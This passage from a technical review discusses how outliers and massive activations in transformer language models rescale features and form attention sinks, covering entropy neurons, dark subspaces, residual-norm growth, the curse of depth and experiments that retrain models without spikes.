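The paper's title calls outlier-driven rescaling "essential for transformer training". To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained variants of a dense 2-billion-parameter model, each on 120 billion tokens. The table gives the main results, where "gated attention" means that learned gates scale the output of each attention block.

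| Variant | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipping at 10 or 100 | – | diverged |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Sigmoid in place of SiLU | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, Dynamic Tanh | 32 | 2.041 |
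| Gated attention, gated Dynamic Tanh | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm, sigmoid | 280 | 1.948 |

One group of variants removes or limits the outliers. Dynamic Tanh, which handles each coordinate separately, nearly eliminated them but made the loss much worse, and training was stable only at about a ninth of the ordinary learning rate. (The paper reports a loss increase of 0.259, but its figures for the two models differ by 0.252.) Clipping the stream at 100 or less made training diverge. Replacing SiLU with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1, limited how large the feed-forward outputs could grow and raised the loss by 0.011.

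Two other variants give the model a way to rescale. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before RMSNorm, so a moderate value in the stream can still become an outlier inside the normalisation. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, one of these multipliers reached 7.19, while the ordinary gain at the same coordinate was 0.06. GatedNorm adds a small network after RMSNorm that computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. Both variants lowered the peak and slightly improved the loss. The sigmoid version was worse than the SiLU version without GatedNorm but slightly better with it.

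These results support the idea that models benefit from being able to rescale, but not that they need outliers to do it. With gated attention, clipping every value at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. A model with linear attention, which has no softmax, had a peak of 510 and a loss of 1.933, lower than any full-attention variant's, although it still had outlier dimensions.

Some of the interventions change more than the rescaling. Dynamic Tanh removes every benefit of RMSNorm, including its protection against general growth of the stream. Clipping does not fully prevent rescaling, because RMSNorm's output depends only on the relative sizes of the values. With values clipped at 10, a model could still have an outlier 100 times as large as the rest if its ordinary values were around 0.1. The paper reports one loss per variant and no spread between repeated runs, so differences of a few thousandths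 may not be reliable.

The most direct test is probably a version of GatedNorm with a single gate for the whole vector, so it can only rescale the vector. It reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as the ordinary version did, which is good evidence that the outliers had been rescaling the vector. But its performance was close to the baseline's, so the gains from GatedNorm seem to depend on scaling coordinates by different amounts, which an outlier in RMSNorm can't do.

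Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison in two larger mixture-of-experts models, both with gated attention. In the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, the average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 41.7 to 42.9 with PreAffine and to 43.1 with GatedNorm. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, it rose from 52.7 to 53.0 with PreAffine and to 54.8 with GatedNorm. More than a third of that GatedNorm gain came from one mathematics benchmark, which rose from 53.9 to 62.7. They acknowledge that they did not investigate why training benefits from rescaling.

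### Entropy neurons

The last normalisation in the model is a clearer case because its effect on the prediction is easy to calculate. After the final block, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the divisor grows and nothing else changes, all the scores shrink by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same but the probabilities move closer together. For example, if only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 4, the higher-scoring one has a probability of about 98 percent. If the divisor doubles, the difference falls to 2 and the probability to about 88 percent.

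Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some neurons in the last feed-forward block work this way. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons there with unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the scores. They named them entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Weight decay penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful.

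The explanation lies in the unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 Small maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 scores. The matrix could use every dimension, but its singular values drop almost to zero after about the 755th, so about a dozen directions barely affect the scores. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions. They lengthen the vector without favouring any token, and normalisation then scales the whole vector down, which lowers the model's confidence.

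To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They repeated the test with the divisor held at its original value to isolate the neuron's direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements barely differed. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, leaving only a small fraction in some cases. They found entropy neurons in seven models from five families, including LLaMA2-7B.

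One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right but prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, because language models become very confident on repeated text. When they kept this neuron from rising above its average during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. The neuron also became less active when they disabled attention heads that detect repeated text, so the model adjusts this rescaling to the context.

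An entropy neuron affects every other feature at its token. The model's prediction depends on this effect, so it is not interference. Common interpretability methods would miss it. For instance, direct logit attribution multiplies a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the neuron favours, and for an entropy neuron the result is close to zero.

### Dark subspaces

Massive activations also seem to lie mostly along directions that have little direct effect on the logits. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. He ranked the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix maps them to the logits, and called the bottom 5 percent dark (256 of 5,120 in the 13B model). He suspected that models might use these dark directions to carry information over long distances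 without disturbing next-token prediction.

Some blocks write mostly into the dark subspace. In the 13B model, the feed-forward block in layer 3 adds a vector at the first token that has a very large norm and lies almost entirely in this subspace. The vector stays in the stream until the last few layers, which erase it and replace it with one that encodes the prediction. This matches the rise, plateau and fall of a massive activation.

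Cancedda then removed parts of that block's output on 405 text samples. The loss stayed high until he restored the last 5 percent of directions, so the model needs the dark part. To find out where it matters, he swapped the filtered components between texts at the same position. The first token's vector is the same in every text, so the swap changed every token except the first. Restoring the dark part made no special difference after this swap, but it did when he filtered only the first token. He concluded that the dark subspace mainly supports attention sinks.

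When he kept the dark directions, he could remove many others without raising the loss much. After layer 12 of the 13B model, removing the quarter of all directions just above the dark ones raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

The swapping result is compatible with entropy neurons, which use nearly unread directions at ordinary tokens. An entropy neuron's effect depends on the length it adds, and a swap may leave the length similar because it replaces one token's dark component with another's. Both findings suggest that a model can store a large feature in such directions without adding it directly to the prediction. The feature still rescales the other features, which is probably one reason why the last layers erase the spike.

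### Outlier dimensions and frequent tokens

Not every outlier avoids the unembedding matrix. Suppose that coordinate $j$ has nearly the same value $c$ after the final normalisation, whatever the input. The score of token $t$ then contains the term

$$c\,w_{tj}$$

where $w_{tj}$ is the unembedding weight for that token and coordinate. The outlier gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty. If the weight is higher for common tokens, the coordinate makes the model favour them in every context.

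*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti et al., 2022) linked outlier dimensions to token frequency, and Macocco and colleagues (2025) found that outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens in a model's predictions. Favouring frequent tokens is a sensible default, because overall token frequencies are the best prediction when there is no information about the context. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's predictions are closer to these frequencies when the model is uncertain, meaning that the predictions have high entropy.

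Cancedda found that one singular value of Llama 2's unembedding matrix is far larger than the rest, and that the corresponding singular direction closely tracks token frequency. He did not test whether any outlier dimension lies along that direction.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons" in the last feed-forward block, which move the model's prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. These neurons write along a direction and are not outlier dimensions. One of them moves Pythia-410M's predictions towards the overall frequencies by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts those tokens more often than they occur.

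The tiny gains that Qiu and colleagues found at outlier coordinates nearly remove the outlier from what a block reads. But each normalisation step has its own gains, so an outlier could serve mainly to rescale other features inside the model and still contribute directly to the final token scores. The two effects would then reinforce each other, because a larger outlier would strengthen the preference for frequent tokens and shrink the features that support more specific predictions.

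### Growth with depth

Features written by earlier layers also shrink relative to the whole stream as it grows, even when no single value dominates. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured the length of residual vectors in several models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the length grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. A feature that layer 5 writes and later layers leave unchanged would therefore have about a fifth of its original normalised size at layer 41.

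Heimersheim and Turner suggest that growth in the residual stream is an easy way to get rid of old information. To delete a feature, a block has to subtract its exact strength. As with a massive activation, normalisation hides that strength. A feature of strength 3 divided by 10 gives the block the same input as a feature of strength 6 divided by 20. Making new features 4.5 percent larger in each layer overshadows the old ones without any block having to subtract an exact amount.

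Heimersheim and Turner give some evidence that the growth is built into the weights. In GPT2-XL, the matrices that determine what attention heads write grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random vectors of a fixed size into the feed-forward blocks, the outputs also grew at the expected rate in layers 30 to 43. However, the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real ones, so they are an imperfect substitute.

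*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason why a model might learn such weights. If $L$ layers each write an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, so the next layer has to write a vector of about that length to overwrite it. The paper suggests that the learned gains before each block produce these larger outputs.

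The overshadowing explanation remains a hypothesis. Heimersheim and Turner found that the blocks' outputs were too short to explain the growth if they were unrelated to what was already in the stream, so they must partly point the same way as the existing vector. This strengthens some old content instead of hiding it. The growth isn't universal, since the length falls with depth in parts of some EleutherAI models. The first token also follows an irregular curve, and Heimersheim and Turner expect its vector to be predictable enough to cancel easily.

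### The Curse of Depth

If each layer's input passes through a growing divisor, a given change in the stream has less and less effect on what the later blocks compute. For one pre-norm block $F$,

$$\frac{\partial h_{i+1}}{\partial h_i} = I + \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}$$

where $y$ is the normalised input. The last factor is proportional to $1/r$, as in the derivative of RMSNorm above. Unless the block's weights grow to compensate, the second term fades and the block comes close to passing its input through unchanged.

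Wenfang Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weak contribution of late layers to this effect. They removed one layer at a time from models in the Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek families, and test scores changed little for many of the deeper layers, particularly those after the 18th. In BERT-large, which normalises after each block, the late layers mattered most. Their mathematical argument is less conclusive because it assumes that activations and weights follow independent normal distributions, an assumption that outliers violate. It also derives an upper limit on the gradient, which does not by itself show that late layers do nothing.

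LayerNorm Scaling, the correction proposed by Wenfang Sun and colleagues, multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, so layer 16 receives its input at a quarter of the usual size. Late blocks then add less to the stream, which grows more slowly. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance of the last layer's output fell from as much as 175 to about 25. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the final loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. The benefit shrank when the researchers combined the method with a common initialisation that also reduces each layer's outputs, so they recommend dropping that initialisation.

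Later tests of LayerNorm Scaling gave mixed results. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models for much longer, on 200 to 400 billion tokens. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 at 360 million parameters but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 at 1.7 billion. In the larger model, it lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems from 13.8 to 11.0 percent and raised it on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks from 34.8 to 44.4 percent. Models with LayerNorm Scaling reached their best performance at an earlier layer than ordinary ones, so the method did not make late layers more useful.

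*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports the original diagnosis, although it shares two authors with the paper that proposed it. Muhtar, Song and colleagues trained models with 12 to 32 layers and counted a layer as effective if replacing it with a linear map raised the loss by more than 10 percent. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, compared with 18 of the 32 in the deepest. The variance of the last layer also rose with depth. Adding layers still increased the number of effective layers and lowered perplexity from 13.72 to 13.47.

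The strongest challenge to the idea that growth itself is harmful comes from *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026), which tuned the learning rate separately for each method. At 1.3 billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling beat the ordinary pre-norm design, with an average accuracy of 50.9 percent against 48.0. But in a series of narrow models with 48 to 512 layers, it got worse beyond 96 layers, while the ordinary design kept improving up to 256. This contradicts the expectation in *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small model that uses LayerNorm Scaling, that the method may matter more in deeper models.

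Srivastava and Kanan promote a rival method, LayerRoPE, so independent replication of their results would be useful. LayerRoPE shares one set of gains across all layers and adjusts it by depth, both where a block reads from the stream and where it writes to it. After training, the blocks read smaller inputs and write larger outputs, and the variance of the stream is 4 to 100 times that of the ordinary model. Its average accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters was 52.6 percent, and its loss was the lowest of all the methods at every depth. LayerNorm Scaling reduces the stream's variance and LayerRoPE increases it, but both shrink the inputs to late blocks, so their benefits may come from the smaller inputs rather than the size of the stream.

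## How does a large feature at one token affect the other tokens?

A massive activation at one token affects other tokens through attention. It gives its token an almost constant key, and many attention heads learn to direct most of their attention to that token when no other token has relevant information. In this pattern, called an attention sink, those heads add very little to later tokens. There is much less evidence that a massive activation erases information already held at other tokens. Researchers disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks, because models can learn sinks without them.

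### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token by multiplying its normalised vector by three matrices. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives each one a score $s_i$. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

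A head's attention weights are positive and always sum to 1, so it can't ignore every token. Suppose a head attends to opening brackets, and the text has none. If all 1,000 tokens score 0, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 irrelevant values to the stream. But if the first token scores 10 and has a value vector close to zero, it gets about 96 percent of the attention. The other tokens share the remaining 4 percent, so the head's output is about 23 times smaller.

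An attention head can perform a null operation, or "no-op", by giving a high score to a token with a small value vector, so that the head adds little to the residual stream. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call these small values "value-state drains" in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. They found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B are on average much smaller than those of other tokens.

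Attention sinks got their name from work on streaming, where a model saves memory by keeping only a window of recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that perplexity rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens dropped out of the window. Keeping just four initial tokens brought it back down, although they carried almost no meaning.

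If sinks exist to switch heads off, giving the model another way to do this should make them unnecessary. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio, which reflects how many heads send much of their attention to a sink, was 46.0 percent in the ordinary model. Adding a gate to each head cut the ratio to 6.4 percent when the gate responded to the token's current vector, but only to 41.3 percent when the gate was fixed. Perplexity was 10.1 in all three models. Heads therefore seem to use sinks to switch off for particular inputs.

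### How a spike becomes a sink

At a spike token, RMSNorm leaves every coordinate close to zero except the few that carry the spike, so different spike tokens have nearly the same vector after normalization. In the LLaMA2-7B example from Mingjie Sun and colleagues, the four massive activations have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, at two coordinates of two tokens. If the two largest belong to the same token, that token's spikes are over three times as large as the other's, but RMSNorm without gains turns them into 55.1 and 32.5, and the other token's into 55.0 and 32.7. The attention block therefore receives almost the same vector from both tokens. Pairing 2,622 with 802 and 1,547 with 477 gives an equally close match.

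Each head computes its key from this vector. If $C$ is the set of spike coordinates, $\tilde h_i$ is the normalised value at coordinate $i$ and $w_i$ holds the key weights for that coordinate, then

$$k \approx \sum_{i \in C} \tilde h_i\, w_i$$

The sum has only a few terms, and their coefficients barely change between texts, so each head has nearly the same key for every spike token. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's space. Their formula omits the position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their place in the text, so the attention scores can still vary with the distance between tokens.

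A constant key attracts attention only if the queries of ordinary tokens match it better than they match other keys. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found this closer match in heads with sinks. In a head without a sink, the queries were about equally far from spike keys and ordinary keys. Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances.

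The attention scores before softmax are stronger evidence. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the two spike tokens from layer 3 onwards, right after the spikes appear. Mingjie Sun and colleagues averaged the scores over all heads and found that many scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for the spike tokens were slightly positive. Softmax turns this gap into a large difference in attention.

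The sink ratio also rises with head size, probably because a head needs enough dimensions to separate the spike key from the other keys. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues increased the size of each head from 8 to 128 dimensions, the ratio rose from 4.1 to 46.0 percent. Larger heads also increase the model's total attention capacity, but the ratio still rose when the researchers kept that total fixed, from 11.0 percent with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 52.1 percent with 16 heads of 256.

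The first token does not always fill this role. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B can have its massive activation at the first full stop instead. If the text begins with the special start marker, the marker has the massive activation instead of the full stop. Some models have additional sinks, which *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes as fundamentally different from those at the start marker. How these additional sinks affect the text a model generates is still an open question.

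### Massive activations as a fixed bias

A bias is a constant that a network adds regardless of the input. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations act as biases in two LLaMA2 models. They either set the activations to zero or replaced them with their average over 100 texts, only at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. The table gives perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

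| Model | Change | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

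Setting the activations to zero ruins both models' performance. Random guessing would score about 40 percent on these tests, since three offer two choices and the other two usually offer four. Setting the activations to their mean does almost no damage, so their small differences between texts matter little to the models' performance.

The second result is less surprising given that RMSNorm already removes most variation in a spike's size. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that the models need these exact values. A spike half as large would produce nearly the same key, although the late blocks that cancel the spike would then subtract too much.

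Mingjie Sun and colleagues also looked at what the sinks add to other tokens. They split the attention output at each token into two parts, where $S$ is the set of sink tokens:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{i \in S} p_i v_i + \sum_{i \notin S} p_i v_i$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks' contribution to the attention output was nearly identical at every token and very similar across texts, so the sinks add a roughly constant vector. This is compatible with the no-op account if the constant is small, and even a larger constant would give later tokens no information about the text. A small GPT-2 model with an explicit learned bias in its attention heads performed as well as the ordinary model and developed no massive activations.

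*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes another theory, that the model stores information in the sink and retrieves it later. This can't be the main role of a sink at the first token, because that token attends only to itself and so can't store anything about the words that follow. A full stop could store information about the words before it, since it can attend to them, but normalisation removes most of what distinguishes one spike token from another.

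Image models provide a more direct test because their tokens can attend to the whole image. Some have extra "register" tokens, which earlier researchers proposed gather information about the whole image. Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced all the register vectors at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, an image-classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models, so the registers were acting as constants too.

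### Active and dormant heads

If a sink switches a head off, the same head should have a sink on some inputs and not on others. Guo and colleagues first studied this in an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence begins with a start marker, followed by tokens from a vocabulary of 64. Usually, the next token depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from the letter pairs in Shakespeare. But after any of three trigger tokens (such as "t", "e" and the space), the next token repeats the one before the trigger.

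Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on this task. The feed-forward block learned the letter-pair rule, and the head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head attends to the previous token. At the other 61 tokens, where no copying is needed, it attends mostly to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but left the letter-pair predictions intact. They call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

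Their analysis explains how training could produce this pattern. Take a non-trigger token $v$ for which the feed-forward block already predicts the right probabilities $p_v$. Let $\alpha$ be its score for the start marker, $\beta$ the marker's value vector and $M$ the number of other tokens, all with a score of 0. If token $k$ occurs $M_k$ times and its value adds $\xi_k$ to its own prediction score, the model's output is

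$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \sum_k \frac{M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,e_k$$

where $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 at token $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The first term is already correct, so the other two can only add error. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the last term. This is useful if $\beta$ is harmless, so a small value vector encourages more attention to the marker. But when the marker receives more attention, any error in $\beta$ does more damage, so training pushes $\beta$ towards a small constant. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. With $\beta$ held constant, they show that $\alpha$ grows like half the logarithm of training time.

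The theory does not show that a sink is necessary. Guo and colleagues point out that a model can reach the lowest loss with any value of $\alpha$ if $\beta$ exactly cancels the last term. However, they assume in their proof that every sequence contains the same number of each token. These counts vary in real texts, so one fixed value vector could not cancel the last term in all of them. A high score for the marker would be a more general solution.

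They also found heads in a real model that switch between the two states. Head 25 in layer 16 of LLaMA2-7B is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero raised the loss substantially on the code but had little effect on the articles, so a head that looks useless on ordinary prose may matter on other text.

Training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model, show a sequence similar to that in the artificial task. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rises quickly to between 90 and 100 percent, their value vectors shrink, and the length of the first token's residual vector keeps growing linearly. These measurements come from one layer and one short prompt. Guo and colleagues also list the logarithmic growth of the scores, which the theory predicts, as inconclusive in OLMo.

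### Compression valleys

In the middle layers of many language models, the token vectors appear to collapse onto very few directions and then spread out again near the end. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace these "compression valleys" to massive activations. They put the token vectors of a text into a matrix with one row per token and compute its singular values $\sigma_j$. The share of the total squared length that lies along each direction, and the entropy of those shares, are

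$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions and zero when they all lie along one.

A single long row can lower this entropy on its own. Let $m$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, $R$ the total squared length of the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between vector $x_i$ and $x_0$. The largest squared singular value is the most squared length that the rows can have along any one direction. It must be at least as large as their total along $x_0$:

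$$\sigma_1^2 \ge m + \sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i = m + aR$$

Here $a$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. With $c = m/R$, the main direction's share is at least

$$p = \frac{c + a}{c + 1}$$

and if the matrix has $r$ non-zero singular values and one long vector pushes $p$ close to 1, the entropy is at most

$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

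Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the first token's vector has length 3,000 and the others have length 10. Even if the others are all at right angles to the first, $p$ is about 0.989 and the entropy is at most 0.2 bits, compared with a maximum of almost 10 bits for 1,000 directions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In their main comparison, they ran six models, including versions of Pythia, LLaMA3 and Gemma, on 7,500 mathematics problems. In the layers where the first token's length jumped, the entropy dropped and attention sinks appeared. Across models, changes in the first token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the sink rate. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token at least 30 percent of its attention on average. In two Pythia models,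 all three patterns emerged together after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

Removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3-8B prevented the spike from forming and reduced the sink rate from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these entropy values in bits, but its plots show normalised entropy, so the values may be fractions of the maximum.

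These results don't show that the other tokens lose information. In the 1,000-token example, the 999 ordinary vectors could be unchanged, and deleting the first row would restore the entropy. The LLaMA3-8B experiment has the same problem, because removing a row with a very large norm raises this measure whatever happens to the other rows. A better test would leave the first token out of the matrix and check whether the entropy of the other rows still falls.

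Pre-norm blocks also normalize each row of the raw matrix before using it. RMSNorm without gains gives every row the same length, so the first token accounts for only one thousandth of the total squared length in a 1,000-token text, and the bound is almost uninformative. The normalized vectors could still be compressed if the ordinary tokens pointed in similar directions, but one long vector would not be the cause.

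Tests of the middle layers are also evidence against a large loss of information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the hidden states of each layer. Accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the models, where entropy is lowest. On 32 further tasks that use a model's vectors to classify, group or retrieve texts, these layers did 10 to 20 percent better than early and late ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think compression helps by discarding irrelevant detail, but the same results could arise if the ordinary tokens were never compressed in this way.

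The spike token itself loses information, because normalisation hides most of what makes it different from other spike tokens. Shi and colleagues found that its vector also changes little from layer to layer, which gives attention less varied input. This probably does little harm. Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that the early layers copy the token's meaning to other positions before the spike appears, and that full stops have little meaning to lose.

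### Do massive activations cause attention sinks?

Mingjie Sun et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. both argue that massive activations cause attention sinks. The LLaMA3-8B experiment supports this for a trained model, since the sinks disappeared along with the spike. Guo et al. found something similar in a small transformer with enough layers to develop a spike. When they removed the output of its first layer, attention to the start marker returned to normal. But this also removed everything else that layer wrote.

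Training experiments show that sinks and spikes do not have to occur together. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained models that have sinks but only small spikes, and Guo and colleagues found sinks without spikes in their artificial task. Even a very large spike does not guarantee a sink. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues left the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470, but the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 13.0 percent. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words in short contexts.

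Too much mixing between tokens can make their vectors too similar. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the ordinary ones.

A sink takes most of the attention weight, which shrinks the contribution of ordinary tokens. But if the sink had an ordinary value vector, every later token would receive a large copy of the sink's content. A spike could prevent this by replacing most of that content with a constant vector, which the value matrix can then make small.

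If this account is right, a model could do without massive activations as long as something else suppressed the sink token's value vector. Consistent with this, the paper reports that when massive activations were completely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector restored the attention sinks. Values do not affect the attention weights in their own block, so the recovery must come either through later blocks, whose queries and keys depend on the outputs of earlier blocks, or through further training.

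The two sides are partly answering different questions. In a trained pre-norm model, the queries have learned to match the key that the massive activation produces, so removing the activation can remove the sink. A model that never develops a massive activation can learn to use another key. Massive activations therefore seem to be the usual way pre-norm models form sinks, but heads can learn to switch off without them.

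## Can models be trained without outliers, and what is lost?

Researchers can train models with almost no massive activations, and these models predict text about as well as ordinary ones. This is good evidence that transformers don't need massive activations, but ordinary models may still use them. Several researchers have proposed functions for them, either during training or afterwards. The retraining experiments have mostly measured perplexity and standard benchmarks, so they could have missed other drawbacks, such as reduced robustness to small disturbances.

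### By-product or function?

Shangwen Sun and colleagues regard massive activations as a by-product of the pre-norm design. In this design, nothing limits how much a block can add to the residual stream, so very large values can build up, and the model then learns to use them. They think a different design would work just as well without massive activations.

Others think that massive activations have a function. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) argues that these activations keep gradients under control during training. Fahradyan and colleagues link them to robustness, and the claim that outliers rescale other features would also give them a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) describes the dispute as one between "artifact" and "functional" camps and reports an experiment that supports the functional view.

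Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two questions. One is whether a trained model uses its massive activations. Researchers test this by deleting them and measuring the change in loss $L$, with the trained weights $\theta^*$ left as they are:

$$L(\theta^*,\ \text{spike deleted}) - L(\theta^*)$$

The other is whether a redesigned model could do without them. That requires training design $B$ from scratch and comparing it with the ordinary design $A$:

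$$\min_\theta L_B(\theta) - \min_\theta L_A(\theta)$$

Deleting massive activations from a trained model can do enormous damage even if a model trained without them would perform just as well. The later layers were trained with these activations present, so deleting them gives those layers inputs that never occurred in training. BERT, for example, lost far less accuracy when researchers disabled its outlier coordinates before fine-tuning than after it, because the remaining weights could adapt. Damage from deletion therefore doesn't show that a model has to develop massive activations to perform well.

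If a redesigned model performs as well without the spike, then the spike is replaceable, but the new model may do the same job in another way. LLaMA2-7B collapses when its spike is deleted, but that doesn't rule out a spike-free model of equal quality.

### The 2026 retraining experiments

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one setting or component at a time. The paper gives a budget of 100 billion tokens per model, but the settings in its appendix (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. They recorded perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio, the share of attention heads with a sink. A head has a sink if it gives, on average, more than 30 percent of its attention to some token in the first half of a 64-token text.

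| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Pre-norm, no weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm after each block:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)))$$

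These models have a width of 4,096, so without learned gains a block can add at most $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$ to any coordinate. Reaching a value of 520 would then require at least nine blocks that change the coordinate in the same direction, or gains well above 1. In the query-key variant, the input normalisation applies only to queries and keys.

All three changes to the normalisation cut the largest activation by at least 86 percent, and none raised perplexity. The paper gives one value per design, with no spread between repeated runs, so the improvement from 10.1 to 9.8 may not be reliable, though a large increase in perplexity would probably have been visible.

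The Dynamic Tanh result conflicts with the study of outlier-driven rescaling by Qiu, Huang and colleagues. In that study, the increase in loss corresponds to about 29 percent higher perplexity. Training was stable only at a low learning rate, which may explain part of the conflict. Until someone compares the two set-ups directly, sandwich normalisation is better evidence than Dynamic Tanh that spikes can be removed without worsening performance.

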